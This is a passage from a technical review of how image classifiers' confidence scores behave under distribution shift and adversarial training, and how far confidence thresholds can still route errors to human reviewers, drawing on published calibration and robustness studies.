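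The explanation uses a signed confidence score, called the margin. For two labels, Jones and colleagues measure confidence as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the softmax value of the chosen label. The margin $M$ equals this number for a right answer and minus this number for a wrong one. With a threshold $\tau$ on the same scale, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

$$\frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}.$$

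Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group whose curve centres on 1, the model is right 84% of the time, and a threshold of $\tau = 1$ raises this to 96% of the cases it still answers. In a group whose curve centres on −0.25, the model is right 40% of the time, and the same threshold lowers this to 32%. With bell curves, abstaining raises accuracy in a group if the model is right on more than half of the group's cases and lowers it if the model is right on fewer than half. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result for symmetric distributions.

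Distribution shift makes this worse if the weak group becomes more common. Selective risk then rises even though the images within each group look the same as before. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups. Their method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often don't have.

### Do large pretrained models change the picture?

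For everyday photographs they do, at least as far as calibration is concerned. For medical and satellite images the older pattern largely holds.

Many current vision models first learn from a very large image collection and then adapt to a specific task. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent such models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs. On damaged ImageNet photographs, the older models' expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the severity of the damage, as in 2019, but the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected by the original procedure, ECE also rose for the older models, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for the newer ones, by 0.022 to 0.037.

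The newer models start out underconfident. ConvNeXt classifies 86.2% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but its ECE is 0.094 because its confidence is too low. A shift reduces accuracy more than confidence, which partly offsets this underconfidence.

This helps an operator who reads the score as a probability, but not one who chose a threshold from observed errors. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right 90% of the time on clean images and 80% of the time on damaged ones. The score is perfectly calibrated on the damaged images, but an operator who accepted these answers because of their 10% error rate now gets a 20% error rate.

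Recalibration can also remove the safety margin that underconfidence provides. Hekler and colleagues found that fitting a temperature on clean images raised EVA's ECE at the highest severity by 0.034. When they adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older models to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error for all four. They conclude that the advantage on ImageNet comes from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, not from the design of the networks.

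Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report more favourable results for medical images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new mammography scanners and different ways of staining tissue. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were clearly better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of three improved calibration further. For single models, adding some unrelated photographs of textures to the recalibration data also helped, but it often worsened calibration on unshifted images. The two studies are compatible, since pretraining can reduce calibration error under shift without stopping it from growing as the shift gets worse. Neither study tests whether a confidence threshold still catches the models' mistakes.

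Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained, and left the encoders unchanged. Then they added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not improve calibration for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images. Under moderately heavy cloud, their ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

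Under cloud, the benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10% of images shrank to about zero. But little benefit was possible at the highest severity, where cloud covers the whole image. Average accuracy there was 15%, so dropping 10% of the cases could raise it by at most 1.7 percentage points, even with a perfect ranking. The area of Rabanser's gap is a fairer measure. The last row of the table is approximate because it applies the formula $-a \ln a$ to the average accuracy.

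| | Clear images | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Area of the gap | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Area if the ranking were random | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

On clear images, the area is about a quarter of what a random ranking would give. It rises to about half at severity 3 and about 70% at severity 5. Accuracy falls and the confidence ranking also gets worse, though it remains better than random.

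Many of the errors would also pass a high confidence threshold. Averaged over the three kinds of damage, the satellite and aerial encoders gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9 on at least 14% of test images, compared with 6% for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from the blur and colour changes that developers commonly add to everyday photographs during pretraining, but the two groups of encoders also differ in size and design. The study trained only the final classifier, and adapting the whole encoder to the task might give better results.

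## Why might adversarial training raise or lower a model's confidence?

Ordinary models stay too confident when their inputs change, and adversarial training could make this better or worse. One proof shows that it lowers confidence in a simplified case. The arguments that it raises confidence rest on toy problems, indirect experiments and some guesswork. For escalation, whether confidence rises or falls on average matters less than whether it changes in the same way on every input, because a new threshold can't fix a bad ranking.

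### The pull towards one half

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, analysed a problem with two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability that an input belongs to A, and $\alpha$ the probability that the model gives to A. If $z = 0.95$, then 5 in 100 such inputs belong to B, and even an ideal model gets those wrong. Ordinary training minimizes the expected loss

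$$-z\log\alpha - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha),$$

which is lowest at $\alpha = z$. With enough data, the model would be perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose an attacker alters the input. The attack strength $\beta$ is the amount of probability that the attack takes away from the correct label. When A is correct, the model's probability for A falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\beta$. When B is correct, its probability for B falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\beta$. The expected loss becomes

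$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = z - \beta(2z-1).$$

The same result is easier to read in another form:

$$\alpha - \tfrac12 = (1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right).$$

Adversarial training shrinks the distance between the model's output and one half by the factor $1-2\beta$, because the logarithmic loss becomes very large when the correct label has almost no probability left. With $\beta = 0.2$, a model that gave A a probability of 0.79 would leave B with only 0.01 after an attack, and its loss would be high whenever B was correct. A lower $\alpha$ limits that loss.

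At this attack strength, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.77. No output can exceed 0.80, so an old threshold of 0.80 now escalates practically every case. Moving the threshold to 0.68 restores the old decisions exactly, because a former 0.80 is now 0.68. A uniform pull preserves the order of the cases, so the only harm to escalation is many unnecessary reviews until someone resets the threshold.

A less formal argument also predicts lower confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) points out that models often give confident wrong answers on adversarial examples. Training on those examples with their correct labels should reduce this overconfidence, though it does not fix underconfidence in correct answers.

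Ledda and colleagues also found that most of the 23 robust classifiers they measured were underconfident, and they see a security benefit in this. An attacker who wants a doubtful case to skip human review has to raise the model's confidence, which is harder when it starts lower. This holds only if the threshold stays the same. In the example, a case with $z = 0.70$ needed another 0.10 to reach the threshold of 0.80 before adversarial training. Afterward, its confidence is 0.62, and it needs only 0.06 to reach the new threshold of 0.68. Any remaining protection must come from the attacker's reduced ability to change the model's output.

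### When the pull is uneven

$\beta$ may differ between inputs. An attack may shift the model's output a lot on one photograph and hardly at all on another. The table shows three inputs under ordinary training, under a uniform pull, and under a pull that is strongest on the clearest input.

| True probability $z$ | Ordinary training | Uniform, $\beta = 0.2$ | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.59 ($\beta = 0.4$) |
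| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 ($\beta = 0.2$) |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 ($\beta = 0$) |

The uneven pull has reversed the order of the confidence scores. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold that accepts the clearest input now also accepts the other two. Suppose a system has 500 clear cases like the first row and 500 doubtful ones like the last, and people can review half of the total. After ordinary training, they review the doubtful cases, and the model makes about 25 errors on the clear ones. After the uneven pull, they review the clear cases, and the model makes about 150 errors on the doubtful ones. For these two kinds of input, the order reverses once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.28 on the clear cases, if it is zero on the doubtful ones.

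An uneven pull can also help, by widening the gap in confidence between clear and doubtful cases. This happens if attacks have more effect on doubtful inputs, which seems plausible because those lie closer to the border between the classes. With $\beta = 0.4$ on the doubtful cases and 0 on the clear ones, the confidences are 0.54 and 0.95. The theorem takes $\beta$ as given, so it can't be used to determine which pattern real models follow.

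### What the proof leaves out

Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which no further change to the model would improve its robustness. The proof also assumes that the attack doesn't change the true probability $z$ and that data is unlimited, which removes the uncertainty that comes from having too few examples.

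Holding $\beta$ fixed is a substantial simplification, because the attack strength depends on the model and adversarial training is meant to reduce it. If a network gave the same output for every change to an input within the attack limit, $\beta$ would be zero and the pull would disappear. Such a network may be possible in principle. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined four image datasets and found that images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual attack limit. It then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on data separated in this way.

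Adversarially trained networks fall well short of that on new images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, reports a CIFAR-10 model that classified 84.9% of clean test images correctly but only 56.6% of attacked ones. Attacks therefore still changed its output a great deal on many images.

The most serious gap in the theorem is that it leaves out the errors a human reviewer could most easily correct. As long as $\beta$ is below one half, $\alpha$ stays on the same side of one half as $z$, so the model always picks the more likely class and makes only the errors that an ideal model would also make. Real networks make other mistakes, such as calling a clear picture of a cat a dog.

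### One output for a whole neighbourhood

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reached a related conclusion without fixing an attack strength. The standard objective trains the model to give every altered input $x'$ the true probabilities for the original $x$. If the true probabilities differ between $x$ and $x'$, a model that reports them correctly still incurs a loss. The true probabilities therefore generally don't minimise this objective, even with unlimited data. In a test with a single input variable and 60,000 labelled points, the trained network's probabilities were visibly smoother than the true ones. When the objective was changed to compare the model's output at $x'$ with the true probabilities at $x'$, the network's probabilities came close to the true ones.

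Smoothing lowers confidence in some places and raises it in others. Imagine 1,000 inputs so close together that an attack can turn any one of them into any other. Of these, 900 belong to A with probability 0.95, and 100 are toss-ups. Any difference between the model's outputs gives the attacker something to exploit, so the lowest worst-case loss comes from a single output for all 1,000, equal to the average of the true probabilities:

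$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905.$$

With a threshold of 0.90, the system now accepts every case, including the toss-ups, and makes about 95 errors. An ideal model from ordinary training would have given the toss-ups a confidence of 0.5, so the system would have sent them to a person and made about 45 errors. If the neighbourhood instead contained equal numbers of clear A's and clear B's, the shared output would be 0.5 and every case would go to a person. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers confidence on an input therefore depends on the other inputs in its neighbourhood.

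In an extreme version of this problem, adversarial training creates confident errors on a task that a model could otherwise do perfectly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, considered just two possible inputs, exactly one attack limit apart, each with its own fixed label. They proved that under adversarial training the lowest achievable error rate equals the share of the rarer input. If that share is 10%, the averaging argument gives an output of 0.9 for the common class on both inputs, so the model is wrong on every rare input with a confidence of 0.9. Like the earlier model that gave every answer 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation.

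These proofs assume that inputs with different true probabilities lie within the attack limit of each other. The four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* don't contain images of different classes that close together. An attack within the usual limits therefore can't turn one of those images into an image of another class from the same dataset, but it might still produce an ambiguous image that isn't in any dataset.

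### Certain labels for uncertain inputs

Training labels are usually "hard", meaning they give probability 1 to one class and 0 to the rest. In ordinary training this does little harm on average. If 100 handwritten shapes could each be a 3 or a 5, perhaps 90 have the label 3 and 10 the label 5, and the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9. But if an attack blurs 100 clear 3s until each has only a 90% chance of being a 3, all 100 keep the label 3, so the loss is lowest at a confidence of 1.

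Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, describe this mismatch as hidden label noise. In a simplified example like the one above, they show that it amounts to at least 10% wrong labels. They also derive a general lower bound, whose main term is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the attack limit, $q$ is the average true probability of the labels in the training set, $L$ is a limit on how fast the true probabilities change, and $\sigma_m$ is their smallest curvature. Stronger attacks and more ambiguous data should therefore increase the noise. The proof requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, which can't hold at an input where the label's probability peaks, so the bound is of little use for the clearest images.

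Their experiments are more persuasive. Adversarial training suffers from "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines as training continues. If label noise is part of the cause, ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images should cause a similar decline, and it did. Using random noise ten times as large as the usual attack limit instead caused no such decline, presumably because random noise doesn't push an image towards another class.

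Softer labels also reduced the problem. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with hard labels fell from 47.4% at its best to 41.4% at the end of training. When Dong, Liu and Shang replaced the hard labels with softened predictions from an earlier robust model, it fell only from 49.1% to 48.8%. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, got a similar improvement by penalizing predictions that differed from the running average of the model's own predictions. They also found that two separately trained networks largely agreed on which training images were hardest, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the images. *NoiLIn* (2021) used a cruder method, adding wrong labels on purpose. At least 40% of the labels had to be wrong to reduce overfitting in adversarial training, compared with 20% or less in ordinary training.

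This is good evidence that hard labels damage robust accuracy. That they also leave the model confidently wrong on new inputs is a reasonable conjecture, but these experiments measured accuracy, not confidence. Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence in ordinary networks to the stage when they classify nearly all training images correctly. Dong, Xu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks reach that stage too, with almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images. The theorem's equilibrium, with its permanent attack strength $\beta$, no longer describes such a network on its training data. Longer training might therefore turn an underconfident model into an overconfident one.

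### Beyond the attacks used in training

Adversarial training covers only one kind of alteration, up to a size limit. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot or slightly exceeds the limit. Stutz and colleagues call this overfitting to the training attack. They found that adversarial examples often lie just outside the limit, and they suspect this is because training requires high confidence everywhere inside it. That requirement cannot sensibly extend beyond the limit, because somewhere between an image of a 2 and an image of a 7 the correct label has to change.

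To illustrate the point, Stutz and colleagues blended a handwritten 2 with a 7 in varying proportions. An adversarially trained model gave high confidence to every blend, even those that looked like no digit, so a confidence threshold would have accepted its answers. The failure against unfamiliar attacks is well documented, but Stutz and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and one pair of digits can't show how common the behaviour is. Ordinary networks may be overconfident on such blends too.

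Sometimes an alteration changes the right answer, but a robust model keeps its original one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits. They tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits altered within that limit, the model agreed with people 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand. More robust models disagreed with people more often on these digits.

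The guarantee covers the answer but not the confidence, so a threshold could in principle still catch these errors. The limit of 0.4 is also much larger than the usual limit for colour photographs, which is about 0.03 on the same scale. A change that small will rarely turn one object into another.

### Spreading a wrong answer

TRADES adds a more direct way for errors to keep their confidence. Its objective for one training example is

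$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the model's full set of probabilities and $D$ measures how far two such sets differ. The first term rewards a correct answer on the unaltered input. The second, a consistency loss, rewards giving the altered input the same output, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives it more weight.

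The correct label $y$ doesn't appear in the second term. Zhang and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because it lets developers use unlabelled images. But it also means that the penalty is the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Suppose the model gives an image a 0.95 probability of being a dog and an altered copy 0.60. With the usual choice of $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty is about 0.33 whether the image shows a dog or a cat. If it shows a cat, the drop to 0.60 was useful because it would have sent the altered copy to a human, but training can remove the penalty by raising the probability back to 0.95.

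Training for consistency alone can make a model useless. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always predicts the same class is completely consistent. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which TRADES tends towards such a classifier. They divide a line into strips as wide as the attack limit, with the two classes alternating. The ideal classifier makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip. Always answering "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and TRADES approaches this solution as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The effect is milder at practical settings. On CIFAR-10, raising the consistency weight $1/\lambda$ from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

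An experiment by Dong, Xu and colleagues shows that a network can make wrong answers robust. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a network with TRADES. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on those labels for both clean and attacked images. For roughly the first 25 passes through the data, only accuracy on clean images rose, so the network learned the wrong answers first and extended them to nearby inputs later. Standard adversarial training, which has no separate term for clean images, failed to learn the random labels until the researchers introduced the attacks gradually.

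In the random-label experiment, the first term taught the model wrong answers, whereas in normal training it corrects them, but only on labelled examples. When a trained model misreads a new image, no label corrects it, and its training for consistency may lead it to repeat the mistake on every altered copy. Whether the model would also be highly confident in the mistake is inferred from the objective and wasn't tested in the experiment.

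Sournac and colleagues argue that, ideally, confidence should stay high when an alteration leaves the answer right and fall when it causes an error. A consistency loss doesn't make this distinction, but it doesn't always harm escalation, because it preserves low confidence as well as high. If the model gives a wrong answer at 0.55 confidence on the original image, a consistent model stays near 0.55 on the altered copies, and an attacker can't easily raise the error's confidence above the threshold. Escalation then depends on how confident the model is in its errors on unaltered inputs.

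## Are adversarially trained image classifiers overconfident?

Most adversarially trained image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary photographs, so they are right more often than their confidence suggests. This agrees with the theorem in which adversarial training pulls a model's output towards one half. But low confidence doesn't by itself help a threshold find errors. On unaltered images, robust models separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as conventional models do, or slightly worse. They do clearly better under attacks that resemble the ones in their training.

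### Confidence on unaltered images

Ledda and colleagues took their 23 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under attack. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. ECE doesn't show whether a model is over- or underconfident, so they used a signed version that lets positive and negative gaps cancel. In their text, positive values mean underconfidence. The printed formula would give the opposite signs, but their calibration curves mostly show accuracy above confidence, which supports the text.

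On unaltered images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident, with signed errors (roughly accuracy minus average confidence) of up to 0.39 and 0.19 respectively. The other two models were close to perfect, at −0.01. The most underconfident model classified 86% of images correctly, but its average confidence was only about 0.47. An operator who escalated every image on which its confidence was below 0.9 would send more than half of all images to humans.

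Signed values can still hide confident errors, because the total comes out positive even if a model is too cautious on most images and far too confident on a few. So it helps to look at wrong answers separately, as Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) did in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They compared 71 robust models, also from RobustBench, with conventionally trained models of the same architecture. The two studies share some models, so they aren't fully independent.

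On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the conventional models had high average confidence in both their right and wrong answers, and the robust models had lower average confidence in both. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers, and by this measure the robust models were consistently less overconfident.

However, a model can improve on this measure by lowering all its scores, without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. Among the CIFAR-10 models, two robust ones and their two conventional counterparts were much less confident overall than all the others, yet they were still fairly confident in their wrong answers compared with their right ones. One pair used a design that normalizes values inside the network, and the other averaged three pretrained networks. Since the conventional versions were also unconfident, the low confidence probably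 came more from the design than from adversarial training.

### Is adversarial training the cause?

Besides being adversarially trained, many leaderboard models differ from conventional ones by using synthetic images, stronger data augmentation or an average of the model's parameters over the course of training. Ledda and colleagues describe only two of their classifiers as adversarially trained on the original images alone. These two were underconfident by just 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. Adversarial training may therefore lower confidence only slightly, and the other techniques may explain the larger values in the other classifiers. The comparison by Grabinski and colleagues has a similar weakness, because their conventional models had no extra data even when the robust ones did.

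Long adversarial training on hard labels might turn an underconfident model into an overconfident one, as discussed in the previous section. *Soften to Defend* (2024) provides some evidence for this from CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced overconfidence on clean images and gave better calibration than ordinary training, but calibration error on attacked images rose quickly as training continued. Leaderboards may contain few models with this problem, since developers have good reason to submit the version with the best robust accuracy instead of the last one.

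A larger comparison on ImageNet found no calibration benefit. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) tested 326 models, including 11 adversarially trained models with matching conventional versions. The robust models averaged 74% accuracy and their conventional versions 82%. Calibration error was slightly higher for the robust models (0.0068 versus 0.0056), but the statistical evidence for a difference was weak. These error values combine ECE with a second measure, so they aren't comparable with the ECE values elsewhere. Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated.

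This doesn't contradict the finding that robust models are less confident, because Hesse and colleagues did not report whether the errors came from over- or underconfidence.

### A calibration result that doesn't add up

Grabinski and colleagues also report that robust models are better calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an average ECE of 0.19 compared with 0.67 for conventional models. The 0.67 figure can't be an ordinary ECE if the conventional models are as accurate and confident as the paper shows.

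To see why, let $a$ be a model's accuracy and $\bar{c}$ its average confidence. In bins where confidence is too high, the gap is at most the error rate in that bin, so these bins together add at most $1-a$. Where confidence is too low, the gap is at most 1 minus the confidence, so those bins together add at most $1-\bar{c}$. Therefore

$$\text{ECE} \le (1-a) + (1-\bar{c}).$$

Most of the conventional models classified about 95% of clean images correctly. If their average confidence was also 0.95, their ECE was at most 0.10. An ECE of 0.67 would require an average confidence of 0.38 or lower, but the paper's plots show that it was high. The paper's formula includes an adjustable exponent, which may explain the 0.67. With a very large exponent, the result approaches the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin, which could well be 0.67.

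The 0.19 for robust models is more plausible. It equals the average signed error of the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues measured. If it is an ordinary expected calibration error, the robust models were probably worse calibrated on clean images than the conventional ones, because their confidence scores were too low.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The error-detection results from Grabinski and colleagues are better evidence on escalation, because rescaling the confidence scores doesn't change these results if the scores stay in the same order. The researchers tested each model on unaltered images and under two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the model's internal details and is the usual attack in adversarial training. Square Attack, or "Squares", which few models are trained on, uses only the model's outputs and makes random changes to the image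 until the model misclassifies it or the attack reaches its limit.

On clean images, the robust and conventional models detected errors about equally well on average. Under PGD attacks, the robust models detected errors well, while the conventional models failed to. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for six individual CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, conventional | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
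| Small network, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Small network, robust, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Wide network, conventional | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Wide network, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Wide network, robust, learned activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The conventional models got nearly every answer wrong under PGD, so their exact AUROC values mean little. The more serious problem for escalation is that many of these wrong answers had high confidence, so a threshold would accept them.

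The robust models' confidence scores detected errors better under attack than on clean images. This may be because attacks most easily change a model's least confident right answers. Ding and colleagues pointed out that AUROC can rise when those answers become wrong. The Squares results may also overstate how well confidence detects errors, because an attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves the model barely on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes. An attacker who wanted the error to pass a confidence threshold would keep going.

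The conventional wide network was right on 95.1% of clean images, and the robust one without the learned activation on 89.7%. The AUGRC formula from the section on confidence measures puts accepted errors, averaged over all thresholds, at about 0.4% of all cases for the conventional network and 1.6% for the robust one. Most of this difference comes from the robust network's lower accuracy. If it had detected errors as well as the conventional one, its figure would still have been about 1.2%.

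A model that gets everything wrong has an AUGRC of 50%, and the conventional network comes close to that under attack. The robust network kept about 60% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, which, combined with its AUROC under PGD, gives an AUGRC of roughly 9%. Robust training therefore makes escalation somewhat worse on ordinary images and much better under this kind of attack.

In practice, attacked images arrive mixed with clean ones, so Grabinski and colleagues also compared models' confidence in right answers on clean images with their confidence in wrong answers on attacked images. Under the PGD attack, robust models could use confidence to separate the two, while conventional models failed completely. Under the Squares attack, both kinds of model could separate them only partially, and the conventional models did almost as well as the robust ones. The conventional CIFAR models were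 sometimes more accurate than the robust ones under Squares. The researchers suspect that robust models have adapted to the attacks used in their training and have not become more reliable in general.

The results on damaged images are also mixed. On CIFAR-10-C at the second-highest severity, robust models had lower confidence in their wrong answers than conventional models for every type of damage, and they detected errors slightly better on average. But they were worse at detecting errors when the damage changed the colours (fog, brightness, contrast and saturation). Grabinski and colleagues describe robust models as better on damaged images in one passage and equal to conventional models in another, so the average advantage is probably small. For an outdoor camera, the weakness in fog may matter more than that advantage.

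On clean ImageNet photographs, the conventional model's confidence scores were best at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, this comparison used precision-recall curves, which favour accurate models, and the conventional model was right on 76% of images, while the robust models were right on 53% to 68%. The largest robust model did best under both attacks. Grabinski and colleagues warn against general conclusions because they compared only five robust models.

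The table also suggests that network design can offset some of the AUROC lost on clean images. One design change, modified pooling, alters how the network shrinks an image as it passes through the layers. Another, a learned activation, replaces a fixed formula with one that adapts during training. Both robust networks with one or both changes had better AUROC than the robust network of the same type with neither, although they did not match their conventional counterparts on clean images. The evidence is limited because the learned activation appeared in only one model and the models also differed in other details of their training.

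### Images that are easy to attack

Even conventional models tend to be poorly calibrated on the same images where they are vulnerable to attack. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested three conventional networks, one each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each unaltered test image, they measured the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They then ranked the images by the size of that change and split them into ten equal groups.

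Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. Both were lower in the groups that were easier to attack, but accuracy generally fell more, so the gap was larger. Calibration error was close to zero in the groups that were hardest to attack. On ImageNet, the most easily attacked group was an exception and had fairly good calibration. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the larger training set reduced overfitting.

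When the researchers trained each network five times, the predicted probabilities also varied most between runs on the easily attacked images. That makes confidence on these images a poor basis for a fixed threshold, because retraining alone could move a case across it.

A single temperature can't fully correct this pattern, because lowering confidence enough for the fragile images lowers it too much for the sturdy ones. Qin and colleagues use the link to adjust the training labels, a method that a later section covers. But the link is a correlation in conventional networks, and it doesn't establish that adversarial training fixes calibration. Fragile images may be unusual or ambiguous, and they may remain hard to classify after the training moves the boundaries between classes.

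### When someone manipulates the confidence

An attacker can interfere with escalation without changing any answers. If they raise the confidence of wrong answers above the threshold, no human sees them. If they lower the confidence of right answers, reviewers receive many unnecessary cases. This can also let errors through, because an operator with a growing backlog may lower the threshold to cope. An operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice either attack, because accuracy stays the same.

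*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows that tiny changes to images can make a classifier's confidence scores severely misleading without reducing its accuracy. An ImageNet model was right on 77.7% of images before and after the changes, but afterward nearly all of its most confident 20% of answers were wrong. An operator who accepted only those answers would have done better by choosing cases at random. The attacker must know, or be able to guess, which answers are right.

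In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) found similar damage on CIFAR-100, where manipulation raised one model's ECE from 0.05 to 0.61. Lowering a model's confidence took less effort than raising it by the same amount, which suggests that attackers can more easily overload reviewers with cases than get errors past them. Tools designed to detect ordinary adversarial examples were less reliable at detecting these changes.

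Does adversarial training protect against such manipulation? Ledda and colleagues argue that it does. They measured how far an attacker could push each robust model's uncertainty in both directions, using the entropy of its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely, reaching about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. An image's uncertainty span is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach for that image. A small span means the attacker has little control over the entropy.

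The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, excluding one model whose design makes standard attacks unreliable, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet. An attacker could typically move the entropy across 15 to 40% of its full range. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller spans, but the correlation was weak. One small network had the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 even though its robust accuracy was among the lowest.

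The signed calibration errors show how far the manipulation moved average confidence. Negative values mean overconfidence.

| Robust model | Accuracy | Unaltered | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original images only | 87% | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, most underconfident | 86% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, original images only | 63% | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
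| ImageNet, least underconfident | 56% | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, large recent network | 78% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

When the researchers raised confidence, five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models ended up overconfident. These include both models that had started at −0.01, one of which is the CIFAR-10 model with the unreliable results. The overconfidence was mild on CIFAR-10, at 0.06 or less, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 on ImageNet. The average confidence of the ImageNet model trained only on the original images rose from about 0.57 to about 0.83, though the model still got 37% of its answers wrong.

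As the previous section explained, the protection that Ledda and colleagues attribute to underconfidence largely disappears once an operator lowers the threshold to suit the model. The amount by which an attack shifts confidence is therefore a better measure of protection. Average confidence rose by 0.23 to 0.27 in the four ImageNet models that became overconfident, and by 0.09 to 0.18 in the other four. Robust accuracy was 25 to 35% in the first group and 56 to 60% in the second. On ImageNet at least, the models that best resisted ordinary attacks also had confidence scores that were harder to manipulate.

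Galil and El-Yaniv reached a less favourable conclusion from a single adversarially trained model, finding no significant gain in protection. Their measurements do show some benefit when the changes to the images were very small. At one such size, the average selective risk over all coverages was 14% for this model and 29% for its conventional counterpart. With changes ten times as large, the figures were about 57% and 55%. The model was trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so these results are weak evidence about models trained for robustness.

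The results from Obadinma and colleagues are closer to those of Ledda's group. Manipulation raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of three leaderboard models from 0.14–0.19 to 0.21–0.25, a much smaller change than in the conventional model. The researchers consider these robust models unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration because they were poorly calibrated even before the manipulation. This matters mainly to operators who treat the raw scores as probabilities.

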